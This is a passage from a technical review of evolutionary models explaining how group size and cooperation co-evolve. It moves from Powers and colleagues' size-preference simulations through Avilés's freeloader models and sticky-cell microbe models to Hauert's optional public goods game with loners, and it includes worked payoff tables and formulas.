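| Cooperators' share after the first cycle | 56% | 26% |
| Growth over the second cycle | 3.37-fold | 1.96-fold |

The individuals that started in pairs lag behind for four generations and move slightly ahead in the fifth. By then the pairs of cooperators have grown more than fivefold, while the pairs of defectors haven't grown.

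About 69% of cooperators now carry the preference for pairs, but only 38% of defectors do. Geneticists call such an association between two inherited traits linkage disequilibrium. It was absent at the start, and it arose without any individual having to recognise a cooperator, because cooperators multiplied more in pairs and their offspring inherited their parents' preference for pairs.

In the second cycle, individuals that prefer pairs find their partners in a pool with 56% cooperators, while those that prefer large groups have only 26% among their companions. If everyone instead drew companions from the whole population, in which 41% now cooperate, growth would be 2.73-fold in pairs and 2.62-fold in large groups. Almost all of the advantage of preferring pairs thus depends on the association between this preference and cooperation.

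In a control of this kind, Powers and colleagues still formed groups by size preference but drew each group's cooperators and defectors from the whole population. The size preference did not evolve significantly, and cooperation did not increase.

Their argument is meant to apply to any inherited trait that affects whom its bearer interacts with, such as a tendency to disperse or to mate with relatives. If individuals with the trait tend to live in an arrangement that favours cooperation more than another does, the trait becomes linked to cooperation and spreads. Powers concludes in the thesis that the part of selection on group structure that comes from social behaviour must always favour more cooperation. The example shows that this can fail in a single generation, because the payoffs from social behaviour initially put the pairs at a disadvantage. The conclusion holds only once cooperators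 have had time to become more common in pairs.

### From twenty founders to one

The example begins with many cooperators and a widespread preference for pairs. At the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, nobody cooperated and everyone preferred groups of twenty.

By the end, the average preferred size was close to 1 and nearly everyone cooperated. But for a long time before that, no size had an advantage over neighbouring sizes, so some individuals came to prefer larger groups and others smaller ones. Selection took effect only once mutants appeared that preferred groups of about five or fewer, and a very small preferred size then quickly became dominant. The timing differed between runs because it depended on when these mutants appeared.

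Powers and colleagues traced the delay to the level of cooperation at each size. They simulated populations with the founding size fixed and found that above six founders, making groups smaller by one did not increase cooperation. A mutant preferring nineteen founders therefore had no advantage over neighbours that preferred twenty. They add that if groups started out much larger than twenty, small cooperative groups might never evolve. The limit of 40 on preferred sizes must also have helped, by stopping the preference from drifting even further from small sizes.

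A rough calculation shows why the threshold lies where it does. A lone cooperator among n founders makes up a share 1/n of its group, so in the first generation it earns

(b − c) + c/(2n).

A defector among other defectors earns 0. The cooperator therefore does better if n is smaller than c/[2(c − b)], which is 5 when b = 0.9. This limit would rise to 10 at b = 0.95 and fall to 1.25 at b = 0.6, where even a founding pair would be too large. The calculation ignores later generations, but it suggests that drift has much further to go when cooperation is less productive. The authors say they are not making quantitative predictions and that other settings would only shift the range of sizes over which selection acts.

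In the Snowdrift game, b is larger than c and a lone cooperator earns more than 0 whatever the size of its group, so cooperators can never disappear entirely. The runs with b = 1.1 started with about 17% cooperators, the share that persists in groups of twenty. The preferred size fell from the outset, as each slightly smaller size replaced the one before, and again ended close to 1 with cooperators dominant.

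The difference comes from the between-group variance. This variance is zero when everyone defects, whatever the group size. With 17% cooperators, it is 0.007 in groups of twenty and 0.014 in groups of ten. Powers, Penn and Watson (2008) had already made this point for groups of fixed size in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*. When cooperators and defectors can coexist within a group, group size affects cooperation over a much wider range.

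Powers and Watson (2009) applied the idea to inherited preferences two years before the longer paper, in *Evolution of Individual Group Size Preference Can Increase Group-Level Selection and Cooperation*. They too found that a smaller founding size can evolve because it increases the differences between groups. In the thesis, Powers cites the 2009 paper as finding that this evolution can begin from a much wider range of conditions when the two types coexist.

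The 2011 results therefore support the 2005 conjecture to different degrees in the two games. In the Snowdrift game, selection favors every step from large groups to small ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative groups can take over once they exist, but the population must first reach them by chance.

### When larger groups have advantages of their own

In these runs, group size matters only through its effect on cooperation. Real animals may also be safer in larger groups or able to reach food that a few individuals could not. Biologists call such a benefit an Allee effect. Powers and colleagues added one to the model to see whether small groups would still evolve.

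They used a bonus that depends on group size n and levels off as groups grow:

1/(1 + e<sup>−0.4n</sup>) − 1/2.

It is worth 0.10 to a single founder, 0.33 to each member of a group of four and 0.50 to each member of a group of twenty. Small groups don't simply outgrow their disadvantage, because the simulation scales the whole population back to 1,000 after every generation. Groups therefore stay near their founding size on average, and only those that do better than average grow.

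In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the preferred size no longer fell and cooperation did not evolve. Without cooperators, members of a slightly smaller group get a smaller bonus and nothing to make up for it, so selection now blocks the drift that had previously carried the population to small group sizes. The population stays where it is, even though each member would get 0.73 in a fully cooperative group of four (0.4 from cooperation and 0.33 from the bonus), compared with 0.50 in a group of twenty defectors.

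In the Snowdrift game, small groups and cooperation evolved despite the bonus. At the start, an individual gets 0.68 on average, 0.18 from the game and 0.50 from the bonus. It would get 0.93 in a fully cooperative group of four, but only 0.70 as a single founder with cooperative descendants. So there is now a reason for the preferred size to stop falling before it reaches 1, and it did settle somewhat above 1.

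The two traits were also more strongly associated in the Snowdrift runs. On a normalised scale where 0 means no association, the average was 0.62 at the end of the Snowdrift runs and 0.12 at the end of the Prisoner's Dilemma runs. In the Snowdrift runs, cooperators preferred small groups, while the remaining defectors mostly preferred much larger ones because they could not last in groups with few founders. These defectors slightly raised the average preferred size once cooperation had become common.

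Some cooperators also drifted towards preferring larger groups. When no defectors preferred a slightly larger size, cooperators could move there and get the larger bonus. Defectors then appeared at that size by mutation and multiplied, and the cooperators that had kept to smaller groups took over again. Powers reports that such episodes were rare and short. They show that the final size is a compromise. Cooperators do best in the largest groups in which defectors can't establish themselves, and that limit holds only because mutation keeps producing defectors in larger groups.

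A larger bonus could outweigh the gains from cooperation in the Snowdrift game as well. In the thesis, Powers suspects that other pressures on group size in nature will often be too strong for the benefits of cooperation to overcome.

### Defectors in small groups

Defectors should benefit from joining cooperators in their small groups, and nothing in Powers's models keeps them out. An individual can't change groups during a cycle, but a defector can inherit the cooperators' size preference or acquire it by mutation. If enough defectors do so, one might expect the association between cooperation and small groups to disappear.

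*Individual Selection for Cooperative Group Formation* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2007) describes an earlier and simpler model, in which individuals inherit a preference for groups with either 4 or 40 founders. The population starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors for each preference. Individuals live on a shared resource, and larger groups receive more of it per head. Cooperators reproduce 10% more slowly than defectors but use half as much of the resource for each offspring, so the same supply gives a group of cooperators twice as many offspring as a group of defectors.

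When the types are compared two at a time, defectors in large groups seem likely to win. Large groups beat small ones whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and defectors beat cooperators in large groups. Defection and large groups do increase for roughly the first twenty cycles.

But as defectors multiply in the large groups, the cooperators they exploit there disappear. The remaining cooperators are mostly in groups of four, and from about the tenth cycle the defectors that prefer groups of four gain at their expense. Defectors therefore follow the cooperators by leaving more offspring where the cooperators are, rather than by moving. This makes small groups more common. Cooperators lose ground in each mixed group of four, but groups without defectors produce so many more offspring that cooperators gain overall. Eventually the cooperators that prefer groups of four take over completely.

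In the earlier example of the public goods game with r = 3, defectors followed cooperators into groups of four, and defection spread there because the groups were still too large for cooperation to be advantageous. The small groups in the 2007 model also end up with a mixture of types, but they are small enough for cooperators to increase from any mixture, so their size protects cooperation even when defectors are present.

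In the thesis, Powers tested whether the size preference had merely served as a label that brought cooperators together. He replaced it with an arbitrary number that affected who grouped with whom but not group size, which was fixed at twenty founders. Cooperators sometimes became more common by chance among the individuals with a particular number, but defectors soon had the same number and exploited them. No lasting association developed between any number and cooperation, and cooperation did not increase. A label doesn't help cooperators if defectors can carry it too, but a preference for small groups changes what happens to the defectors that share it.

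In all of these models, no one can join a group after it has formed. After groups have grown for a few generations, some consist entirely of cooperators. A defector that entered such a group in the Prisoner's Dilemma would earn about 0.9, more than twice what the cooperators there earn, and it wouldn't have to rely on the next random grouping to place it with cooperators. Powers mentions migration between growing groups as another trait that could evolve, but his simulations don't include it. The models therefore show that small groups can cope with defectors among their founders, but they don't test whether the groups could cope with defectors that arrive later.

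Mutation within a group poses a similar threat. In the 2011 model, individuals mutate only between cycles, so a group that starts with a single cooperator stays free of defectors until it disperses. Powers can cite an earlier model of the origin of multicellular organisms, by Denis Roze and Richard Michod, in which selfish mutants arise while a colony of cells is growing. Colonies that start from one cell can still outcompete colonies that start from five, because single founders concentrate the mutants in a few colonies, which then fail.

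### Getting the preferred size for free

Individuals in the 2011 model nearly always get the group size they prefer. The simulation lines up the whole population from the largest preference to the smallest and fills groups in that order. A mutant with a rare preference joins others whose preferences are close to its own. Powers concedes that no real population sorts itself like this, but thinks a process based on local encounters could produce much the same result.

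The argument requires only that individuals that prefer small groups live in them more often than others do. Powers and colleagues point out that some mammals keep newcomers out once their group has reached the size they prefer, and that some birds inherit preferences for colony size. They expect that if such control reduces fitness or is imperfect, the association between preferring small groups and cooperating will be weaker and selection for small groups slower. Powers suggests varying how closely group size matches preference in future simulations. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the effect would remain if, for instance, half of all individuals ended up in a group of the wrong size.

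The model also supplies a separate place for every group, whether a thousand individuals form fifty groups of twenty or each found a group alone. If there were only a hundred suitable places, most single founders would have nowhere to go. Powers acknowledges that a limit on the number of groups could favour larger founding sizes, much as the Allee effect does.

Asexual reproduction also helps, because it passes on the two genes together. With sexual reproduction, the offspring of a cooperator that prefers small groups and a defector that prefers large ones could inherit cooperation with a preference for large groups. Powers expects this to weaken the association without destroying it. If individuals mate within their groups, both parents will usually have the same size preference, so fewer offspring will inherit a mismatched pair of genes. This is plausible, but he did not simulate it.

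### Cooperation with oneself and with relatives

In the model, group members interact with themselves as well as with each other, so half of a cooperator's encounters in a founding pair are in effect with itself. If it met only its partner, the first-generation payoffs in the worked example would be 0.15 for cooperators and 0.45 for defectors, the same as in very large groups. Cooperators therefore have an initial advantage in pairs only because they receive a share of their own contribution.

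This also affects what kind of dilemma the players face. In groups of two, three or four, an individual whose companions all defect does better by cooperating, since a lone cooperator earns more than 0. Such groups therefore aren't playing an n-person Prisoner's Dilemma as defined earlier, which requires defection to be better whatever the others do. Powers and colleagues use the term to mean that defectors earn more than the cooperators in their own group, which is still true here. As in the linear public goods game, one effect of small groups is to weaken the dilemma itself.

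The assumption that cooperators share in the benefits they provide is realistic for a microbe surrounded by its own enzyme, but not for a bat that gives blood away. In the thesis, Powers argues that the distinction matters less when groups last for several generations, because cooperators then become a smaller share of mixed groups whether or not they benefit from their own help. Fletcher and Zwick found that random groups can support strong altruism if they stay together longer, which gives this argument some weight. As a group grows, a cooperator's companions increasingly include its own siblings and cousins, so its help benefits copies of its genes even when it gains nothing directly.

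The simulations without an Allee effect lead to groups with a single founder. All members of such a group descend from that founder, and because mutation occurs only in the pool, they are genetically identical. The correlation F between members in Hamilton's condition is then 1, so helping spreads whenever it raises others' fitness by more than it lowers the helper's. One could therefore object that the model only reproduces kin selection (the spread of a trait through its benefits to relatives) and doesn't explain cooperation in groups of unrelated individuals.

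Powers and colleagues accept the first half of this. They regard between-group variance and relatedness as two measures of the same thing, and say their results can be described as either group selection or kin selection. They claim to add an explanation of how high relatedness arises. Hamilton's condition takes relatedness as given, whereas in their model it evolves as groups with many unrelated founders give way to groups with one.

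This is a fair reply, but it narrows what the model can show about choosing group size. An individual that prefers a single founder starts alone and lives among its descendants, so it isn't really choosing a few companions. Its group is much more like a bacterial colony that grows from one cell, or an animal that develops from a fertilised egg, than a pride of lions or a team of fishermen. The groups of four in the 2007 model and the somewhat larger groups that evolve with an Allee effect are better examples of cooperation between unrelated founders, though relatives also make up more and more of these groups as they grow.

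The authors also suggest that the two games could follow one another in evolution. A population might first evolve small groups because of a Snowdrift-like activity, and the high relatedness in those groups could then support more costly kinds of help that would never have started in large groups. This would solve the problem of drift in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the groups would already be small. The authors did not simulate this sequence, which would require individuals to use the same groups for both activities.

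Starting with large groups makes sense for the activities Powers and his co-authors have in mind, in which individuals can't avoid affecting one another. A microbe that feeds on a shared resource leaves less for its neighbours whether or not it seeks them out. But an animal may be able to hunt or raise young alone. Leticia Avilés had modelled such activities in 2002, and her population starts with solitary individuals.

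## Models in which solitary individuals evolve to form groups

In Avilés's 2002 paper, *Solving the freeloaders paradox*, solitary individuals can evolve two separate traits, a tendency to join groups and a tendency to cooperate inside them. A freeloader joins without cooperating. Muhlrad (2002), in *UA Biologist Offers a Solution to the ‘Freeloaders Paradox’*, a press release from Avilés's university, gives the example of pine bark beetles. A beetle that finds a suitable tree gives off a pheromone that attracts thousands of others. Most help infect the tree with fungi that kill it, but a few may simply lay their eggs in the tree the others have prepared. The paradox is that freeloaders should multiply until nobody cooperates, which leaves no reason to live in groups.

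### Free to join, costly to cooperate

Garcia and De Monte, in *Group formation and the evolution of sociality*, trace Avilés's result to two assumptions. The first is that joining a group carries no fitness penalty in itself, although cooperating does. The second is that, for a given level of cooperation, members' fitness rises with group size up to a point and then falls.

Both assumptions have precursors in her other work. Avilés (1999), in *Cooperation and non-linear dynamics*, added a factor to a population growth equation to represent the synergy of cooperation, which increases with group size. Avilés, Abbot and Cutter (2002), in *Population Ecology, Nonlinear Dynamics, and Social Evolution. I. Associations among Nonrelatives*, combined a hump-shaped fitness function with a possible loss of fitness from cooperating. In their simulations, unrelated individuals bred together for one generation,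 and group living and cooperation evolved across a wide range of parameter values.

A simple fitness function with these properties is

w = (1 − ag) · n<sup>G</sup> · e<sup>−n/M</sup>.

Here g is an individual's own cooperativeness, G is the average cooperativeness in its group of n members, a sets how much an individual loses by cooperating, and M reflects how many individuals the site can support. The middle factor is the benefit of cooperation, which equals 1 for anyone living alone, however cooperative, and for everyone in a group where no one cooperates. The last factor represents crowding. For a given G, members do best when n = MG.

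Suppose M is 20, cooperators have g = 0.8 and give up 20% of their fitness (a = 0.25), and freeloaders have g = 0. Alone, a cooperator's fitness is 0.76 and a freeloader's is 0.95.

| Cooperators in a group of 16 | A cooperator's fitness | A freeloader's fitness | Best group size for this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.30 | – | 16 |
| 15 | 2.88 | 3.59 | 15 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 8 |
| 0 | – | 0.45 | 1 |

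A freeloader that replaces one of the sixteen cooperators has a fitness of 3.59 instead of 3.30, and it lowers everyone else's by 13%. Garcia and De Monte point out that freeloaders do harm both by reducing what the group produces and by taking up room in it. Because of their higher fitness, freeloaders multiply at first, but as they do, their groups become less productive. With eight freeloaders, a group of sixteen is hardly better than living alone, and with sixteen it is much worse.

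As freeloaders spread, smaller groups become better for their members, and in smaller groups an individual gains by cooperating. A freeloader that switched to cooperating would lose 8% of its fitness in a group of sixteen but gain almost 2% in a group of six, where its own contribution has more effect on the average. In a group of seven, switching would barely change its fitness. If groups always adjusted to the size at which their members do best on average, this population would settle at about 40% cooperators, in groups of six or seven. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well each type does depends on how common it is. It allows cooperators and freeloaders to coexist, and is one of two mechanisms Avilés names in her subtitle.

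The other mechanism is a genetic association between joining groups and cooperating. In the example, a cooperator benefits from joining almost any group. With a freeloader as its only companion, its fitness is 0.96, well above the 0.76 it has alone and slightly above that of a solitary freeloader, so groups can begin to form while cooperators are still rare. A freeloader loses by pairing up with another freeloader, and it does better in a random pair than alone only once cooperators make up about 16% of the population. While cooperators are rare, selection therefore favors joining among cooperators but not among freeloaders. The genes for joining and cooperating become associated, as the genes for small groups and cooperation did in the simulations by Powers and his co-authors. Avilés's rule for forming groups may strengthen the association, because individuals are more likely to join a group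 the more social members it already has.

### Solving for size and cooperation together

The example allows only two levels of cooperation. If cooperativeness can take any value, group size and cooperativeness each depend on the other. In *It takes grouping and cooperation to get sociality*, van Veelen, García and Avilés (2010) treat them as two traits to be optimised together and solve three specific models this way. At equilibrium, no other group size would be better for members given how much they cooperate, and no member would do better by cooperating more or less given the group size.

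For the function above, if everyone has the same g, these conditions are

n = Mg

a/(1 − ag) = (ln n)/n.

The left side of the second equation is the proportional loss from cooperating slightly more, and the right side is the proportional gain. The gain is divided by n because a change in one member's effort changes the group average by only 1/n as much. Solving the two equations for different values of M and a gives the following equilibria.

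| Site capacity M | Cost a | Group size | Cooperativeness g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 10.5 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 11.5 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 0.36 |

A higher cost leads to smaller and less cooperative groups. Doubling the capacity M from 20 to 40 adds only one member to the group and cuts cooperativeness almost in half. More capacity makes larger groups attractive, but each member of a larger group has less reason to cooperate, and a less cooperative group gains less from being large.

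A population can also settle on a stable group size with some cooperation but still gain far less from cooperation than it could. In the group of 10.5, for example, fitness would roughly triple if every member doubled its cooperativeness.

Solitary life without any cooperation also meets both conditions. If nobody cooperates, the best group size is 1, and an individual living alone gains nothing by being cooperative. But with M = 20, pairs do better than solitary individuals once average cooperativeness exceeds only 0.07. In a pair, cooperating slightly more brings a gain of 35% per unit of g and a loss of about 20%, so cooperativeness rises and larger groups become worthwhile.

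The analytical solutions assume that everyone in the population has the same traits and that group size doesn't vary by chance. Van Veelen and his co-authors relaxed both assumptions in simulations, and the results still matched the predictions quite closely. A more serious worry is that groups may not be able to stay at the size best for their members, since an outsider can gain by joining a group already at that size.

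### Sticky cells

Garcia and De Monte's 2013 model removes both assumptions they identified in Avilés's. Being drawn to others now lowers an individual's fitness, and no group size is inherently better than another. They have in mind microbes such as social amoebae, which live as single cells while food lasts and gather into a fruiting body when it runs out.

Each cell is either social or asocial. A social cell produces a kind of glue, which reduces its payoff by c but makes it more likely to attach to others and makes its group more cohesive. Cohesion is a public good, so if m of a group's n members are social, every member gains bm/n. A cell that stays alone gets no benefit, but still loses c if it is social. The same gene affects both whether a cell joins a group and what it contributes there.

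Groups form from random sets of T cells. One cell in each set acts as the recruiter, and every other cell gets one chance to attach to it. Cells that fail to attach remain alone. After reproduction all the cells disperse, and the next generation forms new groups.

Suppose two social cells attach with a probability of 81%, a social and an asocial cell with 27%, and two asocial cells with 9%. Social cells then attach three times as often as asocial ones, but they are no more selective, because both types are three times as likely to attach to a social cell as to an asocial one. Garcia and De Monte call this kind of interaction blind, and it requires the middle probability to be the geometric mean of the other two.

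The following results assume b = 3, c = 1 and sets so large that a cell gets back a negligible share of its own contribution.

| | 40% of cells social | 80% of cells social |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social cells in every group | 67% | 92% |
| Social cells that get into a group | 49% | 70% |
| Asocial cells that get into a group | 16% | 23% |
| Average payoff of social cells | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| Average payoff of asocial cells | 0.32 | 0.65 |

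All groups have the same composition, so social cells don't have better company than the asocial cells in their groups. Within a group, each asocial cell earns 1 more than each social cell. Yet when 80% of the population is social, social cells earn more on average, because most asocial cells are left outside and get nothing. Statisticians call such a reversal between the parts and the whole Simpson's paradox. In this example social cells increase whenever

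b · x · (0.81 − 0.27) > c,

where x is their share of the population, and this means whenever x exceeds 62%.

The assortment that Fletcher and Doebeli's condition requires does exist, but one sees it only by counting the cells that stay alone and so have no companions. If every cell ended up in one of these large groups, both types would have the same companions, and social cells would earn 1 less than asocial ones.

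Garcia and De Monte see signs of this in brewer's yeast, where a gene called FLO1 makes cells stick together in clumps that resist chemical stress. In mixed populations, most cells in the clumps are sticky, while those outside are more often non-sticky. This fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if sticky cells preferred each other, so it doesn't show that cells attach regardless of type.

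### How large the groups become

When every cell is social, 19% of them remain alone in this example, and the rest form groups with an average size of 0.81T. The benefit b and the cost c don't affect this size. A larger T raises the share of social cells needed for sociality to spread, but only up to a limit below 100%. Garcia and De Monte conclude that cooperation in very large groups may need no sophisticated explanation. This matters for microbes because an amoeba's fruiting body can contain around 100,000 cells.

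This is encouraging for large groups, but the modellers still choose T. The cells' stickiness determines how many of the T candidates join, and a group of a thousand does no better or worse in the model than a group of ten with the same composition. The model explains why cells would come to live in groups, but it explains much less about which group size they would settle on.

The threshold is also an obstacle because a rare social mutant finds almost no other cells to share with and dies out. In simulations that began with only asocial cells, repeated mutation eventually carried a finite population over the threshold. The outcome also depends on how easily asocial cells attach to social ones. If they attach as easily as two social cells do, sociality can spread from a smaller fraction of the population but can't take over completely. Once most cells are social, an asocial cell gets into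 groups just as often without making glue, so the two types coexist. If they attach as rarely as two asocial cells do, sociality is harder to establish but more secure once it has spread.

### Evolving stickiness gradually

Real cells vary in stickiness. For instance, the number of times a stretch of DNA repeats within the FLO1 gene affects how strongly cells adhere. *The evolution of adhesiveness as a social adaptation* (Garcia, Doulcier and De Monte, 2015) therefore lets adhesiveness z take any value from 0 to 1. Adhesiveness lowers a cell's payoff by cz, and each group member receives b times the group's average adhesiveness. Two cells attach with a probability equal to the geometric mean of their adhesiveness, so in a uniform population a share 1 − z remains ungrouped.

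The question is then whether a slightly stickier mutant can spread in a population where all the others have the same z. Let h(z) be the rate at which extra adhesiveness reduces a cell's chance of being left alone. A sufficient condition for stickiness to increase is

b · z · h(z) > c.

The left side is the mutant's advantage in joining a group, multiplied by what it receives there. The full condition adds the mutant's share of its own contribution, which is negligible in large groups. Under the attachment rule, h(z) is one half in very large groups, so adhesiveness increases from any starting value above 2c/b.

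With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is two thirds. In a population with z = 0.8, a mutant with z = 0.81 loses 0.01 by being stickier and gains about 0.012 by getting into groups more often. In a population with z = 0.5, a mutant with z = 0.51 also loses 0.01 but gains only 0.0075, because groups there are less cohesive and less beneficial to join. Stickiness increases above the threshold until every cell belongs to a group of size T, and declines below it until every cell lives alone.

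A mutant no longer needs others like it to be common, because it already lives among fairly sticky cells. But the population has to be fairly sticky from the start, unless b is many times larger than c. Garcia and colleagues think this initial stickiness is realistic, because stickiness varies widely among microbes for reasons unrelated to social life, and cells have quickly evolved sticky secretions in laboratory experiments. In small populations with a low limit on group size, stickiness sometimes began to evolve by chance alone.

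They also argue that altruism came first in this process and mutual benefit later, contrary to the usual expectation. While most cells are alone, a stickier mutant gets back almost nothing from its own glue. Once all cells live in groups of T, it gets back b/T per unit, which exceeds the cost c if b/c is greater than T. If b/c is between roughly 2 and T, extra stickiness is altruistic throughout the process.

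This result depends on a narrow definition of altruism. Garcia and colleagues compare what a mutant loses by making extra glue only with its share of the cohesion the glue adds. They leave out its better chance of getting into a group, which is the main reason stickiness spreads. A cell that makes extra glue and gets into a group because of it is more like someone paying an entrance fee than someone making a sacrifice. The result is more convincing as a claim about the order in which different benefits become important.

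In the basic model, the population ends up entirely grouped or entirely solitary. In simulations, two more realistic assumptions each produced a mixture. The first is that groups above a certain size get no benefit, as when an amoeba's fruiting body grows too tall and topples over. The second is that stickiness disproportionately harms very sticky cells. In both cases stickiness settled at an intermediate level, and groups of varying size coexisted with a stable share of solitary cells, as biologists observe in slime moulds.

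### Cells that move

The geometric-mean rule describes which cells stick together but not how they meet. *Differential Adhesion between Moving Particles as a Mechanism for the Evolution of Social Groups* (Garcia, Brunnet and De Monte, 2014) simulates cells as particles that move across a plane at constant speed. Particles repel each other when very close and attract each other at slightly greater distances, and social particles attract more strongly. After a fixed time, an algorithm identifies the groups, and the particles reproduce according to the same public goods game. They are then scattered at random.

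Blind stickiness could still lead to sociality and sizeable groups, but no groups formed when particles moved too fast or too erratically, were too sparse, or attracted each other only at very short range. Where groups did form, some particles stayed outside them, though no rule assigned them there. This makes the role of solitary cells in the simpler models more credible, because such cells arise from movement and limited time.

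### Why groups grow in these models and shrink in others

In the model by Powers, Penn and Watson, groups shrank from twenty founders to about one. This model differs from those in which solitary individuals evolve to form groups mainly in what a cooperator loses by being alone.

| | Cooperator on its own | In a group of cooperators only |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
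| Hump-shaped function, group of 16 | 0.76 | 3.30 |
| Sticky cells with b = 3 and c = 1 | −1 | 2 |

Powers and his co-authors assume that sharing is unavoidable. A single founder therefore still shares with its own descendants, so cooperation remains useful when the group begins with one individual. Because payoffs depend only on the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator gains nothing from having other founders, who may be defectors.

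In the models by Avilés and by Garcia and De Monte, individuals can do the task alone, but they do it better together. A solitary cooperator gets none of the social benefit, so it gains by joining others even at the risk of meeting freeloaders. How large groups then grow depends on how fitness changes at larger sizes. If fitness is a hump-shaped function of group size, groups stop growing when crowding outweighs the benefits of cooperation. In the sticky-cell models, the only big difference in fitness is between being alone and being in a group, so groups grow to whatever limit the modellers impose.

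The contrast comes partly from where the simulations begin. A population of solitary individuals can only move towards larger groups. If a population with the hump-shaped function began in groups of forty, selection would favor smaller ones, as it did in the model of unavoidable sharing. Conversely, when Powers and his co-authors gave larger groups an advantage of their own, cooperators in the Snowdrift game settled on groups with somewhat more than one founder. When living in groups has advantages but also carries a risk of exploitation, the two approaches can reach intermediate sizes from opposite directions.

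The outcome also depends on how well an individual can live alone. In the sticky-cell example, an ungrouped asocial cell gets 0. If every ungrouped cell instead got 0.5, before subtracting any payoff lost to making glue, the social type would have to make up 76% of the population, rather than 62%, before it could spread.

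## Models in which players stay out or groups form at random

In the sticky-cell models, cells stay alone because they fail to attach to others. Players may also stay alone on purpose, like Rousseau's hunters, who can either join a stag hunt, which needs several of them, or catch a hare by themselves. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) builds on this example with a public goods game in which players may decline to take part and are then called loners. Players in this game don't prefer any group size or know anything about each other.

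### The optional public goods game

The modellers repeatedly draw N players at random from a large population and invite them to a linear public goods game. Each player has decided in advance whether to cooperate, defect or decline, so the choice can't depend on who else accepts. Players who decline, called loners, get a fixed payoff σ. If S players accept, they play the game among themselves, and each cooperator contributes 1. A sole participant also gets σ. Since σ lies between 0 and r − 1, loners do better than members of a group of defectors but worse than members of a group of cooperators.

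In a group of S, a participant gains 1 − r/S by defecting rather than cooperating. With r = 3, this gain is positive only in groups of more than three. If a share z of the population are loners, each of the other N − 1 invited players joins with probability 1 − z. For N = 5, a participant can expect the following:

| Participants, herself included | Gain from defecting | Probability with 20% loners | Probability with 50% loners |
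|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 15% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 41% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 41% | 6% |

On average, defecting gains her 0.25 when 20% are loners and loses her 0.04 when half are.

To get a general formula, one first averages 1 − r/S over all values of S from 1 to N, which gives 1 − (r/N)(1 − z<sup>N</sup>)/(1 − z). This average wrongly includes the case S = 1, in which there is no game and nothing to gain. That case has probability z<sup>N−1</sup> and a value of 1 − r, so taking it out adds (r − 1)z<sup>N−1</sup>. Defectors therefore earn more than cooperators by

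1 + (r − 1)z<sup>N−1</sup> − (r/N)(1 − z<sup>N</sup>)/(1 − z).

*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002), the better-known paper on the game, gives the same expression. It contains neither σ nor the ratio of cooperators to defectors, because both types have the same mix of co-players on average and are equally likely to find no one to play with.

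With r = 3 and N = 5, cooperators start to do better than defectors when loners make up 46% of the population. At that point, the groups that play have three members on average. Rearranging the formula shows that cooperators and defectors always do equally well when the average size of these groups equals r, whatever the number of invited players. With ten invited players instead of five, loners must make up 76% of the population before cooperators do better, but the groups that play again average three members. This fits Peña's finding that only average size matters in the linear game.

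It also explains the condition on r. A group that plays has at least two members, so the average group size cannot fall below two, however many loners there are. If r is 2 or less, defectors always earn more than cooperators. The population may then have a brief burst of cooperation, but it always returns to being nearly all loners.

### Why the population cycles

When r is above 2, each strategy creates the conditions for the next to spread. Suppose r = 3 and σ = 1, and nearly everyone cooperates. Groups have close to five members, so defectors earn about 0.4 more than cooperators and spread. Once most players defect, participants earn almost nothing and loners earn 1, so loners spread. When more than 46% of players are loners, the groups that play are small enough for cooperators to earn more than defectors on average. Cooperators then become more common among participants, and once they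 make up more than half, participants earn more than loners. Participation rises, groups grow, and defectors again earn more than cooperators.

Under the replicator dynamics, the population circles forever around a balance point of 46% loners and 27% each of cooperators and defectors, without getting closer to it. How widely the population swings depends on where it starts. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, reports that Semmann and colleagues later found such oscillations in an experiment.

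These cycles bring the players no benefit in the long run. The share of loners grows when the population's average payoff is below σ and shrinks when it is above. After a full cycle the share is back where it started, so the average payoff over the cycle must equal σ. By the same reasoning, cooperators and defectors each earn σ on average. This is why the title of the 2002 paper mentions the Red Queen, in whose country one has to run to stay in the same place. Players do as well as if the public good had never existed, but the option to stay out keeps them from getting stuck in universal defection, where they would earn nothing.

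For a similar reason, a more productive public good doesn't make participants more cooperative. If a share f of participants cooperate, those who find partners earn f(r − 1) on average, and over a cycle this has to match the loner's payoff, σ. So f averages σ/(r − 1), which is a half when r = 3 and a third when r = 4. At the balance point, raising r from 3 to 4 cuts the share of loners from 46% to 20%, but the share of cooperators stays at about 27%, so the increase in participants is all defectors. A higher loner's payoff does raise the cooperators' share of participants.

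### Does the cycle ever stop?

Hauert and colleagues stress that their mathematics describes a special case in which the swings neither grow nor shrink, and a small change in how players learn can alter this. In their 2002 paper, they also consider players who occasionally switch to whatever strategy is currently best. The swings then die down and the population settles at the balance point. If players instead copy anyone doing better than themselves, however small the difference, the swings persist in simulations.

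*Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) divides the population into two parts. Players from both parts meet in the same games but imitate only members of their own part. Many starting points then lead to a steady state. If one part begins with nearly everyone using the same strategy, however, the swings grow until almost the whole population moves from one strategy to the next. Even when the population settles, cooperation is no more common than at the balance point of the original model, because the overall shares of loners and cooperators are the same.

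In these cases, the distribution of group sizes stops changing. With r = 3 and N = 5, about 33% of the groups that play are pairs, 39% have three members, 23% have four and 5% have five. But individual players don't settle on a size, and the same player may be in a pair one time and in a group of five the next, depending on who happens to be invited. The average settles at r because contributing stops being an advantage at that size, not because groups of that size are especially good for anyone.

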